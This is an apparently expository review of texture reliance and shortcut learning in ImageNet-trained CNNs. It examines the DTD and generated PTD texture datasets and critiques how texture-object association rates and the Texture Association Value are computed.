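# Texture reliance in CNN image classifiers: measuring texture-object associations and what they reveal about shortcut learning

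## What texture reliance is and when it counts as a shortcut

An image classifier relies on texture if it loses accuracy when the surface patterns of objects, such as fur, stripes or a knit, are removed or changed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional neural network (CNN), on a close-up of elephant skin that filled the whole image and showed no outline of an animal. The network classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence, followed by indri (a lemur) at 10.3% and black swan at 8.2%.

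That answer is a good guess about where the skin came from, but it looks worse next to the network's answer for a companion picture, a photograph of a cat that the researchers rendered in the same elephant skin. People still call that picture a cat, while the network's top answer was again Indian elephant, at 63.9%.

### From pixels to a class name

A CNN classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and outputs a score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list. Its early layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a particular local arrangement of brightness and colour. Later layers apply further filters to those responses and so cover larger areas, and the last layer produces the scores. Most networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. The labels name objects rather than textures, although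 a few, such as velvet and wool, come close to naming textures.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that scores every small patch of an image separately for each class and then averages the patch scores. The position of a patch makes no difference, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Standard networks combine distant parts of an image to some extent, but BagNet makes it easy to see how a repeated pattern can add up evidence for a class. In a close-up of skin, for example, nearly every patch counts towards the same class.

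A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $o_j$ is the score of class $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_i \exp(o_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Only the differences between scores matter. In the elephant example the winning class got about ten times the probability of black swan, so its score was higher by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The two scores might have been 3.3 and 1, or 13.3 and 11; the ratio would be the same. "Confidence" in this literature usually means the highest of these probabilities. It reflects how far the winner is ahead of its rivals, which is not the same as how well the image fits the class.

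The probabilities also have to sum to one, and no entry on the list stands for "none of these". *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this the closed world assumption and warns that it causes problems with inputs unlike anything in the training data. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), a classifier for cats and dogs has to label a cactus as one or the other. The classifier can still be confident in such cases. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing, and its output had very low uncertainty for some of them.

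Which object label a classifier gives to images of polka dots, and how consistently it gives that label, can be informative, but the mere fact that it gives one is not. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) found that a ResNet-50 assigned about a quarter of polka-dotted images to the class "bib", a large share given that there are 1,000 classes.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) compares confidence scores for texture images with a chance level of 0.001. This baseline is too low, because the largest of 1,000 probabilities that sum to one is always at least 0.001. The paper's count of very confident predictions is more informative. Over 25,000 texture images, roughly 7% of the 362,880 in the dataset, got an object label with more than 96% confidence.

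### Texture, shape and colour

A texture is a repeated local surface pattern that stays recognisable in small patches. Global shape is the outline or overall arrangement of an object, and local shape is the form of its parts, such as a beak or a handle. Colour is an image's chromatic information, considered apart from layout and pattern. These definitions work for clear cases such as zebra stripes and bicycle frames, but published definitions vary in ways that affect results.

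Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, which means roughly that every part of it has the same statistical make-up. Many bottles side by side count as a texture by this definition, even though each bottle has a shape, and their experiments included some texture images of this kind. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also count high-frequency variation and fine surface detail, which need not repeat. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, use a stricter definition, in which the pattern has to repeat consistently within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb or a dishrag. They define shape as geometry that does not repeat, including local shape, which distinguishes an iPod from a comic book even though both have a rectangular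 outline. A single deep wrinkle in an elephant's hide would probably count as texture under Burgert and colleagues' definition but not under Kim and colleagues'.

Nobody has settled the border between texture and shape, because what counts as texture depends on the size of the patch. Hoak and colleagues asked ten graduate students to choose the texture in each photograph from four names, and compared their answers with the output of an automatic method. For several pictures of snakes, the students chose "swirly", while the method's output was "flecked". The students were apparently going by the coils of the body, while the method's answer matched the pattern of the scales. Hoak and colleagues attribute this to the human tendency to attend to shape. That may be right, but "swirly" was one of the texture names, and a tightly coiled snake that fills the frame does form a repeating pattern of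 curves. From closer up, each scale is a small shape with an outline.

BagNet shows that local information is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but it leaves open how much of that information is texture and how much is local shape. The model reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy (the correct class was among its five highest scores) from patches of only 33 by 33 pixels. Researchers often cite this result as proof that textures are enough. But when Brendel and Bethge looked up the patches that counted most, they found flamingo beaks, typewriter keys, and the fingers of anglers holding up a tench. The model may recognize features such as beaks by their local shape rather than their texture.

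### When a texture is a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Most possible rules do not fit the training images. Some fit those images but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. Of the rules that pass both tests, shortcuts are the ones that fail on images that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution images).

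Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have separated the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures singles out shape as the right rule. That expectation comes from the designers, and the paper concedes that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

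Whether a texture is a shortcut therefore depends on the task and on the conditions under which the classifier has to work. Hoak and colleagues contrast two strong associations they found in a ResNet-50, one between a waffled pattern and waffles and the other between paisley and aprons. The waffled pattern is the main thing that separates a waffle from a pancake, so a classifier should use it, but paisley has nothing to do with whether a garment is an apron. Elephant skin is an intermediate case. It is a real attribute of elephants and a good cue in most photographs, but it is a mistake to treat it as the whole definition of the animal. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, give the example of the hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's.

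Hermann and colleagues point out that even a statistically optimal classifier gives some weight to a secondary cue that correlates with the defining one. They therefore measure shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the secondary cue minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. They argue that any excess comes from the cue's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, rather than from how well it predicts the label. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both partly predicted the class. When the circle was large enough, a ResNet-18 relied on its colour even though the square's colour was the better predictor. Textures and backgrounds also tend to cover a large part of an image, which may be one reason networks learn them so readily.

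Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the pixels can disrupt. Polka dots on bibs may count as a shortcut under one definition and not another. Under the causal definition they are a shortcut, since dots do not make a piece of cloth a bib. Under the adversarial one, it depends on how fragile the network's response to dots is, which has little to do with bibs. Under the definition from 2020, they are a shortcut if the rule fails on images that matter to the user, such as plain bibs or polka-dot ties, and researchers can at least test that.

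### Four claims about a texture

Much of the disagreement about texture comes from running together four claims that call for different tests.

A texture is sufficient for a label if the network gives that label when shown the texture alone, as in the test with the elephant skin. Brendel and Bethge ran this kind of test on a larger scale by scrambling photographs into textures, which kept the local statistics but destroyed the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, another CNN, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Tests like this cannot show whether the network would have done just as well without the texture.

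A texture preference means that a classifier follows texture rather than shape when the two indicate different classes. Measuring it requires conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. On such images, ResNet-50 chose the texture class in 77.9% of the cases where it chose either the texture or the shape class.

A texture is needed if accuracy drops without it. The direct test is to remove or change the texture while altering the rest of the image as little as possible. Hoak and colleagues instead argue that texture is needed by comparing different photographs. They find that networks are much more accurate on photographs that contain the usual texture of their class than on those that do not. But the two groups of photographs may also differ in pose, background or difficulty, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of texture.

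Finally, a texture may be over-represented in the training data. This is a claim about the photographs, not the network. Hoak and McDaniel suggest that ImageNet's bibs often have polka dots, and they found several examples, but by their own account they only glanced through some of the images. A proper check would compare the share of bibs with dots to the share in other classes, such as shower curtains and ties.

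A texture can be sufficient for a classification, and preferred over shape, without being necessary, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that elephant skin adds 4 points to a network's score for "elephant", that an elephant's outline adds 3, that a cat's outline adds 3 to "cat", and that no other class ever scores above 2. Skin alone yields "elephant", so the texture is sufficient. A cat in elephant skin also yields "elephant", by 4 to 3, so the texture is preferred. If the skin texture is removed from an image of an elephant, the outline still yields "elephant", by 3 to at most 2, so the texture is not necessary. These results hold whether or not elephant skin was unusually common in the training photographs.

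Studies of texture reliance have tested different claims, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Until about 2018 most researchers assumed that CNNs build up edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, and a 2017 study reported that they had a shape bias like that of children. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a 2018 preprint published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, overturned that view with evidence of a texture preference, while BagNet provided evidence that local features are sufficient for classification. In 2024 Hoak and McDaniel studied which textures a network had learned, rather than how strong the bias was, by tabulating its predictions for texture images. Burgert and colleagues challenged the texture account in 2025 by testing whether networks need texture, and found that a ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with the texture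 smoothed away. The finding about preference is now in dispute too. On new images that Kim and colleagues built in 2026, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

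## Choosing the texture images

Tabulating a network's predictions for texture images can reveal associations only with the textures in the collection. If a classifier associates wood grain with violins, the table will not show this unless the collection includes wood grain. A high number in the table may also reflect an object in the images rather than their texture. For example, a photograph labeled "striped" may show a zebra, and the prediction "zebra" then reveals little about how the network responds to stripes.

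Researchers have used textures picked to match particular object classes, photographs sorted by descriptive words, and images from a text-to-image generator.

### Textures picked to match known classes

Geirhos and colleagues collected 48 texture photographs, three for each of 16 everyday categories such as elephant, bottle and clock. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and the textures for man-made things were often groups of the object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept a texture only if all four networks in the study classified it correctly. This suited their conflict images, because a texture can compete with a shape only if the network can recognise the texture by itself. But the networks' near-perfect accuracy on these textures results from the selection, so it is not evidence that networks recognise most textures.

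Kim and colleagues object to some of the 16 categories, including boats and cars, because plain metal surfaces provide little information about an object's class. For their own images, they chose classes with rich and distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag.

Hoak and colleagues have a more basic objection that also applies to the new categories. If the researcher decides in advance which texture belongs to which class, the experiment cannot find pairings the researcher would probably not think of, such as polka dots with bibs.

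### Photographs sorted by descriptive words

The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) avoids that problem because its labels are adjectives. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) started with 98 English texture words from an earlier psychological study. They dropped words about surface shape, such as "corrugated", and words with no clear visual counterpart, such as "messy". They also merged near-synonyms like "coiled" and "corkscrewed", which left 47 words.

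Next they downloaded about 100,000 images from Google and Flickr by searching for these words and related terms. Crowd workers removed poor images and those not almost entirely filled by a texture, and three workers voted on each remaining image. The researchers then checked a shortlist of about 200 images per word by hand and kept 120 for each word, or 5,640 in all.

Hoak and McDaniel used DTD for their first table of associations because a word like "bumpy" does not suggest any one ImageNet class. However, DTD's classes are much more loosely defined than a set of elephant-skin close-ups. Its labels are the words people would use to describe a picture, and a slab of marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at once.

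Many of the pictures are also far from uniform. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, measured this by splitting each image into maps of its detail at several sizes and orientations. If $E_k$ is the strength of one kind of detail at each place in the image, their score is

$$H = \sum_k \frac{\text{standard deviation of } E_k}{\text{mean of } E_k}$$

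A pattern that is equally strong everywhere scores close to zero. Only 599 of the 5,640 DTD images were uniform enough to meet Zhao and Simoncelli's standard for their own training images. An image can fail this strict standard merely because of uneven lighting or a slanted camera. Still, a picture with one large vein running across a leaf has a layout as well as a texture, and a network may respond to either.

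### Generated images

In *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) built the Prompted Textures Dataset (PTD) to get far more images per texture. They added nine words, including "hairy", "leathery" and "feathered", to DTD's 47. They then wrote prompts from a template with five slots: artistic style, spatial arrangement, colour enhancer, colour and texture. One prompt is "impressionistic randomized vivid red striped texture". Only the texture slot must be filled.

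Counting the empty option, their lists contain 4 styles, 3 arrangements, 9 enhancers and 8 colours, so the 56 textures yield

$$4 \times 3 \times 9 \times 8 \times 56 = 48{,}384$$

prompts. The paper gives twice that number, 96,768, with five images for each. Its counts for pairs of words fit the smaller figure, with ten images per prompt: "woven" and "blue" occur together in 108 prompts, and the paper lists 1,080 images for the pair. Either way the total is 483,840.

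Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022, produced the images. Its safety filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, to compare each image with a secret list of words for explicit content. The filter replaces close matches with a black image. Hoak and McDaniel report that it flagged up to 60% of their initial images, although their totals (133,857 flagged and 483,840 passed) give about 22% overall. Nearly every prompt with the word "paisley" led to at least one flagged image.

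The researchers switched off the filter to inspect the flagged images and found nothing explicit, but they noticed that these images tended to be smoother, duller and noisier than the others. Since they replaced every flagged image with a new one from the same prompt, PTD probably has fewer smooth, dull textures than it would have had without the filter.

The last stage removes weak images. In the 2024 version, Hoak and McDaniel used CLIP to score how well each image matched its full prompt, then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of every texture class, leaving 362,880 images (6,480 per class). The 2025 revision adds two filters before this one, based on an image's spatial frequencies (how fine its detail is) and the variance of its patches, and ends with 246,285 images.

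Because the CLIP filter scores each image against the whole prompt, it can reject an image that has the right texture but the wrong colour or style. Veined textures with the word "muted" in the prompt scored 23.2 on average, against 29.5 for woven textures in blue. Setting the cutoff within each class protects veined textures as a group, but the muted ones are still more likely to be removed than the others.

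Nine people each rated 100 images from 1 to 5 for quality and for representativeness, meaning how well the image fitted its description. The 900 images came from the collection before filtering, so the researchers could compare the average ratings of all the images with those of the images that passed the filters. With the CLIP filter alone, average quality rose from 3.87 to 3.94 and representativeness from 3.56 to 3.66. With all three filters, the averages reached 4.00 and 3.72. These gains are small, and 900 images amount to only about 16 per texture.

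Anyone who wants to repeat published results should check which version of the dataset they have. Hoak and colleagues computed their association scores from 362,880 images, but the public download, Hoak and McDaniel's *Prompted Textures Dataset (PTD)* (2024), contains 246,285 in both its first release (November 2024) and its May 2025 version. Because 246,285 is not divisible by 56, the download's 56 texture classes cannot all be the same size, and a score that pools predictions across textures has to account for this.

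### When the picture shows the object

Researchers often use DTD to study how classifiers react to unfamiliar images, because its pictures supposedly contain none of ImageNet's objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 of the pictures by eye and found ImageNet objects in 25.6%. Pictures in the class "striped", for example, often show zebras.

Some of the overlap is evident from the category names. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, noted that the "bubbly" texture category overlaps with ImageNet's "bubble" class, and removed it along with "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled". Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ImageNet objects in 20.0% of the remaining images.

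All four removed classes, along with "striped", are among the eight with the strongest associations in Hoak and McDaniel's table for ResNet-50. The network assigned 73.1% of honeycombed images to "honeycomb", 65.5% of cobwebbed images to "spider web" and 38.1% of striped images to "zebra". Hoak and McDaniel argue that the honeycomb result suggests reliance on texture, because the honeycombed images also include things like bathroom tiles. With a rate that high, the network may well have classified some of the tiles as honeycombs. But the overall figure does not show how many, and this problem could be much worse for stripes.

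Suppose 40 pictures in a hypothetical set of 120 striped pictures show zebras, and the network labels all 40 correctly. If it also labels 6 of the other 80 pictures as zebras, the association rate is 46 out of 120, or 38.3%. Excluding the pictures that show zebras reduces the rate to 6 out of 80, or 7.5%.

Contamination is harder to spot when the object and the texture have different names. Wu, Timm and Maji (2020), in *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, asked people to describe the DTD images and discarded two classes, because "freckled" consisted mainly of human faces and "potholed" of roads. In Hoak and McDaniel's table, the top three objects for "freckled" are lipstick, seat belt and Band Aid. All three are found on or near people, so the network was probably responding to the faces. "Sprinkled" shows a similar pattern, with ice cream, dough and pretzel, which are all foods.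 Top classes that belong to one scene are a warning sign of contamination, even before anyone looks at the images.

There is little evidence that generated images are less likely to contain objects. Hoak and McDaniel computed the Inception Score of PTD. This score is high when an ImageNet classifier gives confident answers for single images and varied answers across the set. Some PTD textures scored as high as 9.02, far above the scores for DTD. They considered whether the images might contain objects, but rejected the idea because of the human ratings. However, the raters scored only quality and fit to the description, and a picture of a waffle iron could do well on both for "waffled texture". None of the raters' optional comments in the paper mentions objects, which is mildly reassuring.

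### Colour, generator habits, scale and missing words

DTD's labels ignore colour, as Wu and colleagues note, so red and green dots fall into the same class as black ones. The effect of a colour that happens to accompany a texture can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the texture. ResNet-50 assigned 16.9% of the striped images to "tiger", and colour may well separate these from the zebras. Hand-picked textures have the same weakness. Burgert and colleagues found that the textures in the images by Geirhos and colleagues also included colour and even parts of outlines.

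PTD balances colours across textures better, because its template combines every texture with the same list of colours. The images may be less balanced than the prompts, though, because the generator picks a colour when a prompt doesn't name one, and the CLIP filter then removes some combinations more often than others.

A generator also learns associations between words and images from captioned pictures, so a request for a knitted texture may well produce the wool and colours of a typical jumper. One of the raters noticed that a colour word often changed the background too. If a classifier labels the knitted image "cardigan", the link may come as much from the generator's associations as from the classifier's. An association that appears with PTD but not with the DTD photographs of the same texture is therefore suspect. Agreement between the two is better evidence, but they share 47 words,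 and both ultimately depend on pictures from the web.

Generated textures also differ from photographs in their fine detail. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers purely on images from thirteen generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, and tested them on real photographs. Training on generated images instead of photographs reduced accuracy much more for classifiers that worked from patches of nine by nine pixels than for those that worked from depth maps, which contain no surface pattern. Images from newer generators tended to produce less accurate classifiers than images from older ones, so replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a recent model might not improve the textures. The study applies to PTD only indirectly, because it used pictures of objects and used them for training.

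Resizing an image changes the scale of its pattern. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), DTD images range from 300 by 300 to 640 by 640 pixels. Hoak and McDaniel resized them to 256 by 256 before cropping the centre. A stripe 20 pixels wide therefore shrinks to 17 pixels in the smallest images and to 8 in the largest. If the network associates only broad stripes with an object, the association rate for "striped" depends partly on the original image sizes. PTD images all measure 256 by 256, but the scale of their patterns depends on the generator.

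The hardest fault to detect is a missing word. Neither collection has a class for wood grain or elephant skin, and "corrugated" was dropped before DTD was created. For "smeared", the most common prediction was "mask", at only 5.7% of the images. Such scatter can be a sign of a poor vocabulary, but it would also occur if the word covered many unlike patterns or if the network had learned nothing about smears. If the table shows no association for a texture, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network has none.

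Hoak and McDaniel suggest adding words such as "elephant skin" to the PTD template, which helps if the researcher already suspects that texture. Zhao and Simoncelli's method of collecting training images needs no words. They cut the photographs of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes, into 128-by-128-pixel squares and kept the million most uniform. To use these as probes, a researcher would first have to sort them into textures and leave out any that came from the classifier's own training photographs.

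### Checks to run first

When an association rate is high, the first step is to look at the images that produced it, such as all the striped images that the network classifies as zebras. The other images in the texture class also need to be sorted by whether they contain an object, so that the rate can be recalculated for object-free images alone.

No one can keep all 1,000 classes in mind while checking images for objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues built an object-free collection, they displayed a network's five most likely classes next to each image and left out ambiguous cases. DTD is small enough to inspect completely. PTD is too large for that, but a random sample can bound how many of its images contain objects. If 100 randomly chosen images of one texture contain no objects, the true share for that texture is very likely below 3%.

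Testing greyscale copies of the images shows how much an association depends on colour. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised greyscale photographs of objects about as well as colour ones, at least for 16 broad categories. So if the "tiger" response drops sharply when the stripes turn grey, the likely cause is the missing orange rather than a general difficulty with grey pictures. Researchers can also vary the colour while keeping the pattern, as Wu and colleagues did with synthetic textures, changing one attribute at a time.

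To test whether an association depends on layout, a researcher can cut each image into squares, for example 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels, and shuffle them. This breaks up the outline of a zebra but leaves most of the stripes. An association that remains after shuffling is less likely to come from whole objects, although a square may still contain an eye or a hoof. The cuts also add a grid of edges, so a sudden rise in predictions such as "window screen" or "crossword puzzle" probably comes from the shuffling.

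A cleaner way to destroy the layout is to synthesise a new image with the same local statistics as the original. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) describes three algorithms applied to the DTD images, which differ in how much they preserve. One by Portilla and Simoncelli produces greyscale textures that preserve most of the structure of regular patterns, while one by Gatys and colleagues also keeps the colours and most of the recognisable content, possibly including the zebra.

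To test the effect of scale, the same images can go through the network at several magnifications with a fixed crop size. Half, normal and double size cover a wider range of scales than resizing produces in DTD. If dots lead to "bib" only when they are about ten pixels wide, the table should list the association as being with dots of that size.

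## Counting and scoring texture-object associations

Hoak and McDaniel built their table of texture-object associations by running the DTD photographs through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They resized each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to the central 224 by 224 (discarding about a quarter of it), and standardised the pixel values with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's training images. The network then scored all 1,000 object classes for each picture, and the researchers recorded only the highest-scoring class.

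The resulting table has 47 rows, one for each texture, and 1,000 columns, one for each object. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of images of texture $i$ that the network assigns to object $j$, the cell for that pair contains the association rate

$$PT_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}$$

Hoak and McDaniel call the association rate the effect size, but in statistics that term usually means a difference from some baseline, and the association rate has no baseline. Each image adds to only one of the table's 47,000 cells, so 5,640 images leave at least 88% of the cells at zero.

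Hoak and McDaniel published the three highest rates in each row for ResNet-50 and for ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family. A selection of the top objects for ResNet-50 follows, with each object's rate on ResNet-152.

| Texture | Top object on ResNet-50 | Rate, ResNet-50 | Rate, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| honeycombed | honeycomb | 0.731 | 0.753 |
| cobwebbed | spider web | 0.655 | 0.691 |
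| waffled | waffle iron | 0.427 | 0.533 |
| striped | zebra | 0.381 | 0.426 |
| knitted | dishrag | 0.331 | 0.417 |
| spiralled | coil | 0.296 | 0.471 |
| dotted | bib | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| polka-dotted | bib | 0.247 | 0.340 |
| paisley | velvet | 0.223 | 0.235 |
| smeared | mask | 0.057 | 0.042 |

Each of the ten textures with the highest rates on ResNet-50 has the same top object on ResNet-152, at a higher rate. The higher rates do not establish that the deeper network relies more on texture, because some of the striped pictures show zebras, and a network that is better at recognising zebras will label more of those pictures correctly.

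Recording only the top class also loses information. If "bib" comes a close second for every dotted image, its rate is zero, the same as if the network had given it almost no probability. ImageNet also divides some things much more finely than others. The network assigned 33.1% of the knitted images to "dishrag", 23.9% to "wool" and 18.8% to "cardigan". Their total, 75.8%, is higher than the share of honeycombed images assigned to "honeycomb". Knitted ranks fifth in the table largely because ImageNet has several classes for knitted things and only one for honeycombs.

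### How precise the rates are

DTD has 120 images of each texture, so chance affects the rates quite a bit. A standard way to estimate how much is the Wilson interval. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. A rate of 0.248 on 120 images gives an interval from about 0.18 to 0.33. The network might assign as few as a sixth of dotted images to bibs, or as many as a third. The order of textures with similar rates, such as dotted (0.248) and polka-dotted (0.247), means nothing.

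The 120 pictures are search results that people selected by hand, but this calculation treats them as a random sample of dotted images. The interval is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, and it does not cover dotted pictures from other sources.

The number of images behind each rate is uncertain too, because 0.248 of 120 is 29.76, not a whole number. For dotted images on ResNet-152, the three published rates (0.415, 0.113 and 0.066) match 44, 12 and 7 images out of 106, and no other total up to 120 fits all three. Some images seem to be missing from that row, and the paper does not explain why. With 106 images, the interval for ResNet-152's rate for bibs is about 0.33 to 0.51, so the difference between the two networks is probably real. Confirming this would require counting the pictures that both networks classified but only one called a bib.

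Reporting the highest of 1,000 rates also tends to overstate that rate, because the class with the highest rate is more likely than the others to have exceeded its true rate by chance. Suppose a network has a true 5% chance of assigning a smeared image to each of ten classes. In a set of 120 images, each class would get about 6 on average, but the highest count among the ten would typically be about 10. The published rate for that class would then be 0.08 instead of 0.05, and a different class would probably have the highest rate in a new set of images.

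Random guessing could not produce the strong associations. If a network chose among 1,000 classes at random, the highest count in a row of 120 images would usually be 2 and occasionally 3, a rate of at most 0.025. The rate for dotted images and bibs is about 10 times that, and the rate for honeycombs is about 29 times that.

The two published tables are consistent with this. The top object is the same on both networks for 38 of the 47 textures. The other nine all have rates below 0.2 on ResNet-50. They include "smeared", where the top object changes from mask to paintbrush, and "pitted", where it changes from pomegranate to switch. A simple precaution is to find the top object with half of the images and measure its rate on the other half.

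### Catch-all classes

Velvet is among the top three objects for 19 of the 47 textures on ResNet-50. It ranks first for paisley, wrinkled, stained, blotchy and marbled images, which have little in common except that they could all show cloth. ImageNet's velvet class probably includes many close-ups of fabric with no visible outline, so the network may use it as a catch-all for surfaces it cannot match to another class.

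A paisley image labelled "velvet" tells us less about what the network has learned about paisley than a dotted image labelled "bib" tells us about dots, even though the two rates are similar (0.223 and 0.248). The network also labels many other textures "velvet", whereas "bib" is in the top three for only dotted, polka-dotted and banded images.

Honeycombed images are less likely than average to be labeled "velvet", although velvet is on the published list of their strongest associations. Velvet is their third most common label, at 2.7%. If every texture has the same number of images, the 19 published velvet rates alone imply that the network labels at least 4.6% of all DTD images "velvet".

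The catch-all classes vary by network. On ResNet-152, velvet appears in the top three for only ten textures, and shower curtain appears for eleven, up from seven on ResNet-50. Excluding velvet by hand would not be enough, so a score has to account for how often the network uses each label across all the textures.

### The Texture Association Value

Hoak and colleagues designed the Texture Association Value (TAV) to do that. It starts from the same counts $N_{ij}$, and its first factor is the association rate $PT_{ij}$. The second looks down the column instead of along the row:

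$$PO_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

$PO$ is the share of all predictions of object $j$ that are made on images of texture $i$. If the network predicts "zebra" only for striped images, then $PO = 1$ for stripes and zebras. If its "velvet" predictions are split equally among ten textures, $PO$ is 0.1 for velvet and each of those textures.

The other two factors depend on entropy, a measure of how widely a set of shares is spread. For the row of texture $i$ and the column of object $j$, the entropies are

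$$TH_i = -\sum_j PT_{ij} \log PT_{ij}, \qquad OH_j = -\sum_i PO_{ij} \log PO_{ij}$$

The entropy is zero if a single class has everything. With natural logarithms, it is $\ln k$ if $k$ classes have equal shares. Hoak and colleagues subtract each entropy from one, so that concentrated rows and columns get higher values, and multiply everything together:

$$TAV_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

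They include the row factor because predictions scattered over many objects look like guesses, and the column factor because an object linked to many textures has no strong link to any of them. The factor $1 - TH_i$ is the same for every object in a row, so as long as it is positive, it cannot change which object ranks first for a given texture. It only affects how that texture's scores compare with those of other textures. Likewise, a positive column factor doesn't change the order of the textures for a given object.

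A small made-up table shows how the factors work together. A network sees 100 striped and 100 stained images.

| | zebra | velvet | bib |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| stained | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The striped row has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is

$$TH = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

and its row factor is 0.50. The stained row is split evenly, so its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and its factor is 0.31.

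Zebra and bib each get predictions from one texture only. Their column entropy is zero, and both $PO$ and the column factor are 1. Velvet gets 20 of its 70 predictions from striped images and 50 from stained ones. That makes $PO$ about 0.29 and 0.71, the entropy 0.60 and the column factor 0.40. The scores are then

- striped and zebra: $0.8 \times 0.50 \times 1 \times 1 \approx 0.40$
- stained and bib: $0.5 \times 0.31 \times 1 \times 1 \approx 0.15$
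- stained and velvet: $0.5 \times 0.31 \times 0.71 \times 0.40 \approx 0.04$
- striped and velvet: $0.2 \times 0.50 \times 0.29 \times 0.40 \approx 0.01$

The network labels stained images "bib" and "velvet" equally often, but the score for "bib" is more than three times as high because the network also labels striped images "velvet".

The same two factors also lower scores when a collection has several words for similar patterns. Suppose we add a third texture, "streaked", to the table, and the network labels its 100 images exactly as it labelled the striped ones. Striped and streaked images now each account for half of the zebra predictions, so $PO$ drops to 0.5 and the column factor to 0.31. The score for stripes and zebras falls from 0.40 to 0.06, although the network has not changed and still calls 80% of the striped images zebras. Both DTD and PTD contain "dotted" and "polka-dotted"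 as separate textures, which lowers the scores of any object associated with dots.

### When the entropy exceeds one

The factors $1 - TH$ and $1 - OH$ are meant to lie between zero and one, but the entropies can exceed one. Three equal shares, for example, have an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The highest possible value is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for a row with 1,000 objects and $\ln 56 \approx 4.0$ for a column with PTD's 56 textures. When an entropy exceeds one, its factor becomes negative, which reverses the order of the scores in that row or column.

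If only one of the two factors is negative, the score is negative, and at least it stands out. If both are, the score comes out positive. Take a texture that the network spreads evenly over ten objects, one of which draws its predictions evenly from ten textures. Both entropies are $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so both factors are $-1.30$, and

$$TAV = 0.1 \times (-1.30) \times 0.1 \times (-1.30) \approx 0.017$$

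This pair has none of the concentration the formula is meant to detect, yet its score is higher than the 0.01 for striped and velvet in the small table.

Real rows easily exceed the limit. Honeycombed images have the most concentrated row in the ResNet-50 table for DTD. The three published rates leave 17.1% of the images for other objects, none of which can have more than 2.7%, so the row's entropy is at least about 1.14 with natural logarithms. The other 46 textures have higher values, so all 47 row factors would be negative. Contrary to what the formula's designers intended, an object that got all its predictions from one texture would then have a negative score for that texture, while a catch-all object with a column entropy above one would have positive scores.

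Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the entropy above which a factor turns negative. With base 10, this limit is the entropy of ten equal shares. With base 2, a factor is already zero for two equal shares, so both scores for stained images in the small table would be zero.

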